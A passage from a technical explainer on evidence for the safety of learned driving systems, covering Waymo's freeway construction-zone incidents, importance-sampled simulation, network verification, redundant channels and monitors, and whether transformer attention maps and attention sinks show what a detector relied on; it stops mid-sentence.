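Even a perfectly chosen measure may not show which of two models is safer. Suppose the team trains a second pedestrian detector, which misses 0.8 percent of people by day and 1.3 percent at night. In the first city, its overall miss rate is 0.85 percent, the same as the original detector's. In the second city, it misses 0.975 percent, just inside the limit, while the original misses 1.725 percent.

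The team could have found this difference by scoring day and night separately, but it can't do that for a condition missing from the test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere.

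Models with the same design can come to rely on different features simply because their training started from different random numbers. One detector might recognise people mainly by their outline and another mainly by their legs. Both would work on a dry day, but a long raincoat would cause trouble only for the second. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in several fields, including image recognition, medical imaging and language processing. In one medical example, models that detect eye disease performed alike on familiar images but differently on images from a type of camera not represented in the training data.

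They recommend stress tests, which check a model under specific conditions it is likely to meet in use. For the detector, these might include raincoats, fog and a dirty lens. The results apply to the particular model tested. If a team approves one trained model and then installs another from the same training procedure, part of its evidence no longer applies, even if the two models have identical test scores.

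### Evidence after an update

The National Academies argue that developers of systems for open roads need to continually collect data about new kinds of objects, retrain the model and adjust how the vehicle responds. Each round of updates improves the system on the cases that prompted it, but makes earlier test results weaker evidence of how the system will now perform.

An overall score doesn't show which errors an update fixed and which it introduced. Suppose the old detector missed 85 of the 10,000 people in the test set and the retrained one misses 60. The retrained detector may have found 25 more people and lost none, or it may have found 70 people the old one missed and missed 45 the old one found. If most of those 45 use wheelchairs, the update has created a new hazard while improving the score. Engineers should therefore compare the two versions person by person and try to explain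 every new miss.

Rerunning the test set takes little time, but gathering new road experience is much harder. The old version's miles are still useful evidence about the parts of the car that did not change, such as the brakes. They are evidence about the new detector only if someone can argue that it behaves at least as well as the old one in the same situations.

Waymo's attempts to fix its freeway problem show how hard that argument can be to make. The company restricted freeway driving after the entries on 18 May and began installing new software on 16 June. According to its filing, the update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Freeway trips began again on 25 June. Waymo had restricted driverless freeway trips for most of that time, so little of the evidence for the fix can have come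 from them.

The problem came back in the autumn. Associated Press reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the repeated entries an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways from 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesperson pointed out that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed those in May.

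Waymo replied that the entries on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and it temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets too. The reply is better evidence of how much harm the cars have done than of how hazardous they are, because whether a car hits anyone in a construction zone depends partly on where the workers happen to be standing. A safety measure based only on crashes would have missed these entries.

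Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that one concerned closed freeway lanes and the other concerned places where people direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a recall notice that lists at least eight entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, and by this account three more cars entered a closure a few days later. These may be the three cars on Route 101, but Associated Press gives an earlier date for that incident, so it is uncertain whether those cars had the new software. The Route 101 cars did enter the closure after the June update that was supposed to prevent it.

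The freeway ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem. To support a claim that cars with the new software enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 independent closures without entering any. Its driverless cars cannot gather this evidence on California's freeways during the ban.

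## Can simulation or mathematical proof replace the missing tests?

Waymo could put its cars through 3,000 freeway closures in a simulator without breaking the ban. Simulated tests can run in parallel, and nobody gets hurt when the car fails. But if dangerous events are as rare in the simulator as on real roads, very rare failures will still take far too long to appear. Engineers can reduce the testing needed by simulating dangerous events more often than they really happen, proving mathematically that a model behaves correctly, or combining components that are unlikely to fail together, but each method adds an assumption.

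### Making rare events common

Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. The car hits 2 percent of these people and never hits anyone else, so its collision rate is 2 in a million encounters. A simulator with a realistic mix of encounters would need about 50 million runs to produce 100 collisions, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 percent.

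Importance sampling gets there much faster. The engineers change the simulator so that half of all encounters involve a van, then give each collision a weight to correct for the change:

weight = real frequency / simulated frequency = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

In 10,000 runs, about 5,000 involve a van and about 100 of those end in a collision. Weighting each collision by 0.0002 gives an estimated rate of 100 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or 2 in a million. Simulating vans at their real-world frequency would take about 50 million runs to produce as many collisions.

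The same correction works for any mix of encounters. Let p(x) be the real probability of encounter x, q(x) its probability in the altered simulator, and c(x) 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The crash rate is then

Σ p(x) × c(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × c(x)

because q(x) cancels out. The right-hand side is an average over the altered simulator, so engineers can estimate it by running that simulator. They must make sure that q(x) is above zero for every encounter that could end in a crash.

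A poor choice of q can still mislead the engineers. Suppose the car also hits one person in a million in ordinary encounters, which raises the true rate to 3 in a million. Only 5,000 of the 10,000 runs are ordinary encounters, so there is a 99.5 percent chance that none of these ends in a collision and the engineers again report about 2 in a million. If one does, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about 200 in a million. The estimates are correct on average, but almost all of them are too low.

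### Accelerated driving tests

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied importance sampling to whole stretches of driving. They simulated traffic using data on how people drive, then trained a neural network to decide when a nearby vehicle should do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and with what probability. The vehicles otherwise drove normally. Because most moments on the road contain no information about crashes, the researchers trained the network only on the critical time steps, dropping more than 99 percent of the total.

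In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. It crashed about once in 6.3 million runs in normal traffic and once in 312 in the more dangerous traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed. Estimating the rate to within 30 percent took 190 million runs in normal traffic and an average of 91,000 in the dangerous traffic, about 2,100 times fewer.

Feng and colleagues also drove a real car, running the open-source driving program Autoware, among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculate that normal traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track.

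Members of the same group have since proposed this kind of test as part of an independent safety assessment. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a newer version of Autoware crashes about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. The tests also showed that the car could stop unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, a fault the developers then fixed.

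However, a car that crashes every 330 miles has little need for accelerated testing, because ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. A car as safe as the average human driver, with one crash in about 330,000 miles, would be a much better test of the method.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes tests of a more capable system, a commercial self-driving truck. Two methods of this kind found rare failures where ordinary random simulation found none. These methods help find faults, but estimating how often the truck fails would also require the importance weights.

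### When the simulator is wrong

The estimated collision rate in the van example depends on how often people step out from behind vans, which the engineers have to supply, and how often the car hits them, which comes from the simulator. If people actually step out in one encounter in 1,000, the true collision rate is 20 in a million, ten times the engineers' estimate. If the simulator draws people more clearly than a real camera shows them, and the car would really hit 10 percent of them instead of 2 percent, the estimate is five times too low. Running more simulated tests makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct either error.

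Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning only that the estimates match, on average, the results from their own simulation of normal traffic. They varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles but left conditions such as weather to future work.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They warn that a simulator that is easier than the real world creates false confidence, and one that produces unrealistic failures wastes engineers' time. Only 61 of the studies measured more than one of the four things that matter: what the sensors detect, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves and whether it is safe. More realistic images alone don't show that a car that passes in the simulator would also pass on the road.

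Liu and colleagues checked their simulator against Michigan's crash records. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. But the researchers had used the same five years of crash data to set how often simulated drivers stop paying attention, according to an earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The close match therefore shows that the adjustment worked, but it is not independent evidence that the simulator can predict anything new, such as how people drive around a driverless car.

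According to the earlier version, the tests bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave it the true positions of everything around the car. The estimate of three crashes per 1,000 miles therefore applies to a car with perfect perception and doesn't measure how well a pedestrian detector works.

To test a detector in simulation, engineers need simulated umbrellas, glare and wet roads that cause the same misses as real ones. They can check this by recreating real failures in the simulator, but a good detector rarely fails, so they have few failures to recreate.

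### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification can cover every input in a set without testing each one. A program called a verifier takes the network, a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet. It either proves that the condition holds for every input in the set, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

A very small network shows how this works. Suppose its output is

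f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) + 0.1

and engineers want to prove that the output is positive for every x from 0 to 1. Each "max" is a neuron that outputs zero until its input becomes positive. Both neurons produce values between 0 and 1, so a quick calculation puts f(x) between −0.9 and 1.1. That range is too wide to prove anything.

The verifier therefore splits the problem at x = 0.5, where the second neuron switches on. The output is x + 0.1 below that point and 1.1 − x above it. In both cases the output is at least 0.1, so the property holds for all infinitely many inputs.

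Each neuron that can switch may double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Practical verifiers avoid most of the splitting into cases by first calculating tighter ranges for the neurons' values.

The standard historical example is ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Researchers built an experimental version from 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons of this kind and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Each network chooses between "clear of conflict" and four turns. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to prove several properties of these networks. One was that the network will not choose "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds.

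The ACAS Xu networks are still a benchmark in the field's annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eleven teams entered and that the problems also included image classifiers, including a vision transformer. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines tight ranges with splitting. The organisers still describe network verification as "an open problem".

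The National Academies judged in 2025 that verification was orders of magnitude behind the best perception models. TinyImageNet, one of the image sets they mention, has pictures 64 pixels square, or 12,288 numbers each. An image from SMIRK's camera contains more than a million numbers.

Another weakness of a proof is that it applies to an idealised network. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their numbers, so an output very close to the limit can cross it when the network runs. Proving a property of the network alone also does not guarantee that the vehicle will behave safely. For this reason, there is a separate competition, described by Sasaki et al. (2026), for verifying networks together with the physical systems they control.

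### Why is "contains a pedestrian" hard to verify?

ACAS Xu's inputs are meaningful quantities such as distance, so an engineer can easily define the set of situations in which another aircraft is less than two kilometres away. A система that detects people in camera images receives only pixel brightness values, and no known formula picks out every image containing a person, which is why engineers train a detector.

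Mathematical proofs usually cover only small changes to a particular image. They start with an image in which someone has labelled a pedestrian, let every pixel change by up to, say, 2 percent, and show that the detector still finds the person. This rules out failures from very slight sensor noise in that image. But if the person takes half a step to the left or opens an umbrella, some pixels, such as those at the edge of a dark coat, change by much more than 2 percent, and the proof doesn't cover the new image.

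Proofs for 10,000 images therefore cover only the tiny neighbourhoods around those images, and the next image from a real road will almost certainly fall outside all of them.

The National Academies note that simple pixel changes often can't describe real-world changes such as different weather. They suggest using a generative model to learn what such changes look like, then verifying the detector over the model's range of settings. Such a proof could cover every degree of rain the model can generate, but as with a simulator, we would still need evidence that the generated rain looks like real rain.

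### Two channels that fail together

Engineers can also combine two moderately reliable components instead of building one extremely reliable one. Suppose a car has two separate ways of detecting a person, called channels, and brakes if either succeeds. Each fails once in 10,000 demands, meaning occasions when the car needs to brake. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together in

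1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million demands

By the zero-failure rule, supporting each channel's figure takes about 30,000 demands, while testing the combination directly would take 300 million.

If the two channels don't fail independently, the probability that both fail is the first channel's failure rate multiplied by the chance that the second fails when the first already has. Suppose one demand in 1,000 occurs in thick fog. Each channel fails 5 percent of the time in fog and once in 20,000 demands otherwise, so its overall failure rate is about one in 10,000. Even if the two channels' failures in fog are unrelated, both will fail in about 2.5 demands per million, which is 250 times the one in 100 million obtained by multiplying their overall rates.

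Butler and Finelli accept multiplying failure probabilities when hardware breaks. Engineers can put two computers in separate boxes with separate power supplies, so it is reasonable to expect their physical faults to be independent. But design faults come from human reasoning, and they may not be independent because two programmers can make mistakes on the same difficult case.

Testing cannot establish whether programs fail independently when the system must be very reliable. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, a system that took their majority vote would fail about three times in 10 billion hours. If two of them instead failed together once in 10 million hours, the system would fail over 300 times more often than that, yet a 100-year test would probably reveal no joint failure.

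In the best-known experiment on this question, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli recount that the average version failed on 0.07 percent of inputs, but versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level, and other researchers' experiments confirmed the result. These programs were far less reliable than flight software, so the experiment can't measure how often more reliable programs would fail together. It does show that having separate teams write the programs is not enough to justify multiplying their failure probabilities.

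Two pedestrian detectors trained on the same images are even less likely to fail independently, because neither has been trained on what those images leave out. A camera and a radar have less in common, but both can miss a child behind a van.

### A monitor simple enough to verify

One reply to Butler and Finelli is to make the second channel very simple. A safety monitor is a small program that checks what a learned component is about to do and overrides it if necessary. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* describes fixed rules that override a neural network's unsafe driving decisions. In *Safe Decision Controller for Autonomous Driving Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a monitor replaces an action that breaks a safety rule with one that satisfies it.

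Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby showed in 2012 how such a monitor could support a numerical claim. They multiply the main channel's failure rate by the probability that the monitor has any fault, instead of by the monitor's failure rate. Suppose the main channel fails once in 10,000 demands, and engineers who have verified the monitor put the chance of a remaining fault at one in 1,000. Even if a faulty monitor fails every time the main channel does, the system fails in at most one demand in 10 million.

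This multiplication is easier to defend because fog, which can make both channels fail at once, can't put a fault into a program that has none. The figure of one in 1,000 is still a degree of belief about a single program, so it needs the same kind of justification as a Bayesian prior.

The monitor must also be able to keep the car safe. A program that brakes whenever the radar detects an object within stopping distance is short and fairly easy to verify, but a proof about its code would support only the claim that the car brakes for every nearby object the radar detects. We would still need to test how often the radar misses objects, and the car would still need the pedestrian detector to distinguish people from cones to avoid ghost braking.

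### Combining proof with sampling

In September 2026, Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, presented a method that proves what it can about a program and tests the rest. It requires a known probability for every input, and works as follows:

1. Run the program on some random inputs and record which branches of the code it takes.
2. Use those branches to divide the possible inputs into regions.
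3. Try to prove that the program always succeeds, or always fails, throughout a region. If the proof works, that region needs no further testing.
4. Run random tests inside the remaining regions, and weight the results by each region's probability.
5. Stop when the remaining uncertainty is small enough. It is the sampling error in the tested regions plus the total probability of any regions left neither proved nor tested.

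In their example, a simple monitor receives a number that is below 50 in 99.43 percent of cases. A single proof covers those cases, so the remaining tests use only numbers of 50 or more. Each of these tests is worth about 176 tests on ordinary inputs.

Ray and Thakkar calculate what this could save for a claim of fewer than one failure in a billion runs, at 95 percent confidence:

| Share of inputs not covered by proof | Test runs needed without a failure |
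|---|---|
| All | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion | None |

In the last row, the claim holds even if the program fails on every input that the proof leaves out.

These figures are calculations, and the experiments were less ambitious. On 126 small benchmark programs, the method gave an exact failure rate for 59, compared with 51 for a version that used only proof. Sampling alone gave no exact answers, but its typical margin of error was smaller, at 0.0005 compared with 0.003. The benchmarks don't specify how often each input occurs, so Ray and Thakkar had to assume a distribution.

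They did not test any learned models. Their tool, DiSE, handles programs that work with whole numbers and always give the same output for the same input, and it requires the inputs to vary independently. They excluded programs that use floating-point numbers, the rounded decimals that neural networks normally use.

The theorem behind the tool applies more broadly than the tool itself, provided that the proofs are correct, the probabilities for the regions are accurate, and the error margins stay valid no matter when testing stops. A network verifier could in principle supply the proofs for a small network such as those in ACAS Xu, which have five inputs that engineers can divide into meaningful ranges.

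For the pedestrian detector, engineers would have to divide images into regions that a verifier can handle and know how likely the next image is to fall in each. Nobody can yet do either for road-camera images. The guarantee also assumes that the operational profile is exactly right, and Ray and Thakkar leave uncertainty about it to future work. Their method is better suited to the conventional code around the detector, such as the calculation of time to collision, once engineers have measured how often each combination of distance and speed occurs.

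## What do attention weights measure?

Engineers who can't test or prove enough about the pedestrian detector can still look inside it. The detector is a transformer, so for every image it calculates attention weights, which set how much each position draws on the others. Engineers can overlay these weights on the image as a heat map. Whether the detector relied on the bright patches depends on what the rest of the model does with the weights.

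### Queries, keys and values

The detector turns each patch of the image into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An image the size of SMIRK's has 1,410 patches if each is 16 pixels square. Each vector occupies one position in a sequence, and the transformer updates the vectors layer by layer.

Within a layer, an attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query represents the kind of information that would be useful at that position, the key represents the kind of information available there, and the value is the information the position passes on.

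To update one position, the head takes four steps:

1. It compares that position's query with every key by taking their dot product, which means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. A better match gives a higher score.
2. It divides each score by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query or key, because longer vectors tend to give larger scores.
3. It converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 become about 7, 2 and 1, and then 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.
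4. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

If the rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the positions, the whole calculation is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. It transforms their outputs and adds the result to the vector already at each position, so the position's own information carries forward along the residual path. A small network then processes each position separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure.

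The standard version of BERT, a language model, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A detector with as many layers and heads would calculate about 286 million attention weights for a single image from SMIRK's camera, so any heat map shows only some of them or combines them.

### Why a weight looks like an importance score

The weights for each position are positive and add up to one, so they can be read as percentages. They require no extra computation because the model already calculates them, whereas LIME has to run the model many times with different parts of the image hidden.

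Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, call each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is" relative to the others. This description is most reasonable for a model with a single attention step just before its output. A transformer has many attention steps, and even within one head, an input's contribution depends on both its weight and the value vector that the weight multiplies.

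### A large weight on a short vector

The other half is the value vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, point out that a head's output is a sum of vectors, each multiplied by its weight. They therefore measure a position's contribution by the length of its weighted vector, after the layer has transformed it. Here is an invented example for one head in the detector:

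| Patch | Attention weight | Length of transformed value | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road surface | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Umbrella | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Coat | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The road surface would be the brightest patch in a heat map of the weights, although it contributes the least. The vectors' lengths are an incomplete measure too, because the vectors for the umbrella and the coat would partly cancel if they pointed in opposite directions.

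The example is extreme compared with ordinary words in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues ran the model on 992 Wikipedia passages and found that the lengths of the transformed vectors typically varied by about 22 percent around their average. The weights were much more misleading for the separator, a token that marks where one paragraph ends. It received very large weights, but its vectors tended to be short where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words), so it contributed far less than its weights suggested.

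BERT also reduces the influence of common words in a way that the attention weights don't show. Rarer words had longer transformed vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length, but a word's attention weight had almost no relation to its rarity.

Weights can still contain useful information. Kobayashi and colleagues used a German-to-English translation model to match each English word to its German counterpart. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 percent using weights and 25.0 percent using contributions. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5 and 60.4 percent, so the choice of layer affected the error rate much more than the choice of measure.

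A weight also depends on what else is in the image. Suppose we add a fourth patch to the example above, and the exponential of its score is 10. The total rises from 10 to 20, and the weights of the first three patches fall to 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, though those patches haven't changed. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) conclude that one score per token can't describe a transformer's behaviour. They give each token two scores, one for its effect on its own and one for how strongly it counts when other tokens are present.

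### The information that stays in place

Attention weights describe only what a head collects, which the layer then adds to the position's existing vector. If that vector is much longer than the addition, it hardly changes, whatever the weights are.

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) measured how much of each position's updated vector came from other positions. It started with the attention weights alone, then added the other parts of the calculation one at a time, ending with normalization, which rescales the vectors to a standard size.

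| Parts of the calculation included | BERT | RoBERTa, a related model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| The above and the residual path | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The above and normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

When the whole attention step is included, on average more than four-fifths of the information at a position was already there, whereas the weights alone suggest that nearly all of it comes from other positions. At some positions in BERT, the share from other positions reached 61 percent. Both models learned by filling in missing words, which for most positions only requires keeping the word that is already there. A pedestrian detector may draw more from other positions, because it has to combine many image patches to recognize a person.

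### A position is not a patch

After the first layer, the vector at a patch's position also contains information from other patches. Suppose the vector at the position of a kerb patch now holds 40 percent information from the kerb and 60 percent from a patch showing a face. In the last layer, a head gives the kerb's position a weight of 0.8 and the face's position a weight of 0.2. A heat map of that layer would make the kerb look four times as important as the face. But if the two vectors are equally long and the one at the face's position still holds only information from the face, then 68 percent of what the head collected came from the face (0.8 × 60 percent + 0.2 × 100 percent).

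Later layers can also cancel what earlier ones added. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case in Qwen3 8B, a language model whose layers contain 72 blocks in total. The 14th block adds enormous numbers to a few entries of certain vectors. These numbers remain through most of the network, until the 70th and 72nd blocks add numbers of similar size with the opposite sign. Attention weights from the middle of the network can't show whether what earlier layers added will still be there at the end.

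Heads within a layer can also cancel each other. If two heads each give the umbrella a weight of 0.5, but one adds a vector and the other subtracts the same vector, their average weight is 0.5 and their combined effect is zero.

Heads also do different jobs. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B language model that responds to apostrophes. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head puts its weight there and adds a long vector. Otherwise it puts its weight on the first token of the text. A heat map of this head would therefore usually show strong attention to the first token, even though the head adds almost nothing in those cases because that token's value vector is very short.

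### Attention sinks in language models

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many positions, whatever its meaning. In language models it is usually the first token. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted the heads in which the first token received more than 30 percent of the attention on average. In LLaMA3-8B, 99 percent of heads passed this threshold on ordinary text, and 91 percent did so on random tokens, where the first token can't have been important to the meaning.

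Barbero and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 80 percent on the Llama 3.1 models:

| Model | Number of heads | Heads with more than 80% of attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78% |

The last column counts heads, but it also implies a minimum share of attention for the first token. If 78 percent of heads in the largest model each put more than 80 percent of their attention on the first token, that token receives at least 62 percent of all the model's attention.

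One cause of attention sinks is the softmax function, which makes a head's weights add up to one. Even when no token holds useful information for the head, the weight must go somewhere, and weight on a token with a very short value vector adds little to the head's output. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than average. When they trained models of up to a billion parameters with a function whose weights need not add up to one, no sinks appeared.

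The first token suits this role because of its position. In these models each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that every later token can therefore draw on the first one, while the first token receives no information from the others through attention. Sun and colleagues placed almost every token in the vocabulary of seven models in the first position, and more than 98 percent of them developed the enormous numbers described above. Normalization then turns the vectors containing these numbers into nearly the same vector every time, which gives the heads a fixed key to match. However, the sinks do not require the enormous numbers. With a different kind of normalization, the numbers almost disappeared but the sinks remained.

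Researchers disagree about whether models need sinks. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks stop information from mixing so thoroughly that the tokens become hard to tell apart. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the special token that normally comes first. They also found stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts, as their theory predicts. Sun and colleagues could suppress sinks without making the model worse at predicting text, for example by adding a gate that can turn down a head's output directly. Both results make sense if a model needs some way to switch heads off and uses a sink when it has no gate.

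Sinks can also occur later in the input. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that a translation model's sinks were language tags and punctuation marks, wherever they appeared.

### Bright patches in empty background

Vision transformers have a similar problem. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found unusually long vectors at a few positions, mostly in uninformative parts of the background. They concluded that the network was reusing these positions for internal calculations, and that this left bright spots in the attention maps. They added registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch, to give the network somewhere else to do these calculations, and the maps became smoother. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors to a small set of neurons and gets a similar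 improvement without retraining.

For a safety reviewer, it matters whether a bright background patch affects the output. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show that the weights alone can't answer this. In DINOv2, an image model, they found two kinds of sink that look the same on an attention map. A null sink has a value vector less than a fifth of the usual length, so it adds almost nothing. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length and adds nearly the same vector to every position. They then altered the sinks and measured how much the model's final vectors for the patches changed:

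| Alteration | Null sink | Broadcast sink |
|---|---|---|
| Set its value vector to zero | Little change | Large change |
| Use a sink's value vector from another image | Little change | Fairly small change |
| Use an ordinary patch's value vector | Large change | Large change |
| Remove the attention to it | Large change | Large change |

A broadcast sink (second row) affects the result, but in the heads they tested it adds much the same thing for every image, so its contribution has little to do with the piece of sky or tarmac highlighted on the map. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) instead links the long background vectors to texture and structure in the image, so it is unsettled how much information they contain about a particular scene.

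The last row shows a risk of deleting sinks. Removing the attention to a null sink forces the head to spread that weight over other patches, so a head that was contributing almost nothing starts to contribute.

Registers don't remove sinks either. Fesser and colleagues found both null and broadcast sinks in a model with registers, now mostly on the registers. Adding gates to another vision transformer eliminated the null sinks but raised broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80 per image.

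*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) argues that long vectors are not the root cause of misleading background patches. It scores each patch instead of using attention weights, and finds that removing the highest-scoring half barely affects accuracy on ImageNet. Its explanation is that a label for a whole image does not indicate where the object is, so the network learns to store information about the object in the plentiful background. Training with a box around each pedestrian might reduce this tendency.

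### What sinks do to a heat map

Suppose a head gives 80 percent of its attention to one patch of empty road, 2 percent to each of five patches showing a person, and the remaining 10 percent to the rest of the image. If the software scales the colours so that the highest weight is fully bright, the person appears at 2.5 percent of full brightness, which is practically invisible. If the engineers delete the road patch and rescale, the person becomes the brightest part of the map. But if the road patch was a null sink, the head contributed little to the output, and the new map makes that contribution look decisive.

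Sinks can distort averages too. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) measured how attention declines with distance in texts of up to 512 tokens. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, average attention to a token 95 places back was 87 percent lower than to one five places back. At 100 places, it appeared to be 267 percent higher. Some of the measurements at that distance were of attention to the first token, so Dangal and Shakya left that distance out of their analysis.

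In images, a sink can also look like a false cue. A reviewer who remembers that the husky classifier relied on snow might see a bright patch of tarmac in an attention map and conclude that the detector recognizes pedestrians by the road. For models that describe images in words, *DEX-AR* (2026) compares attention maps with gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change. The bright background patches had negligible gradients for the word the model was about to produce, such as "cat" or "horse".

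Mistaking a false cue for a sink is more dangerous than the reverse. A reviewer who has learned that bright background patches are usually sinks may dismiss one that is a false cue, such as the stripes of a crossing. To tell sinks from false cues, engineers need at least the lengths of the value vectors, and preferably a test that changes the crossing and measures the effect on the detection.

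## Do attention weights show which inputs drove a decision?

If the detector no longer detects a pedestrian after engineers cover the stripes of a crossing, it was relying on the stripes. Attention maps would be useful evidence if they reliably predicted the results of such tests. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether they do.

The main experiments in this dispute used recurrent networks that classify text, not transformers. A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time and updates a vector, called a hidden state, at each step. These networks processed each text in both directions and produced a hidden state for every word. A single attention layer then combined the hidden states into one vector for classification.

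Attention weights should be easier to interpret in these networks than in a transformer, because each word has only one weight and no later attention layer can cancel its effect. Bad results here are therefore a reason to doubt attention weights in transformers too, although they don't test transformers directly.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that it is dangerous to confuse a plausible explanation, which looks right to a person, with a faithful one, which reflects what determined the output. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

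People can't judge an explanation's faithfulness just by looking at it, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's workings would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Knowing the right answer doesn't help either. If the detector mistakes a statue for a pedestrian, a faithful map should highlight whatever caused the mistake, even if that makes the map look wrong.

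An unfaithful explanation can also help people make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would trust the model more when the highlighting looked sensible. But the highlighting would not show which words the model had used.

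Researchers still use this distinction, as in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which argues that a check on an explanation must be able to show that the explanation is wrong. For attention, that means changing the input words or the attention weights and measuring how the output changes.

### Do the weights agree with other measures?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, began with a comparison. If attention weights show how important each word is, they should rank the words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. The two researchers used two such measures:

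- The gradient is how much the output responds to a tiny change in a word. They calculated it with the attention weights held fixed.
- The leave-one-out effect is how much the output changes when they delete the word.

They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. For every pair of words, one checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

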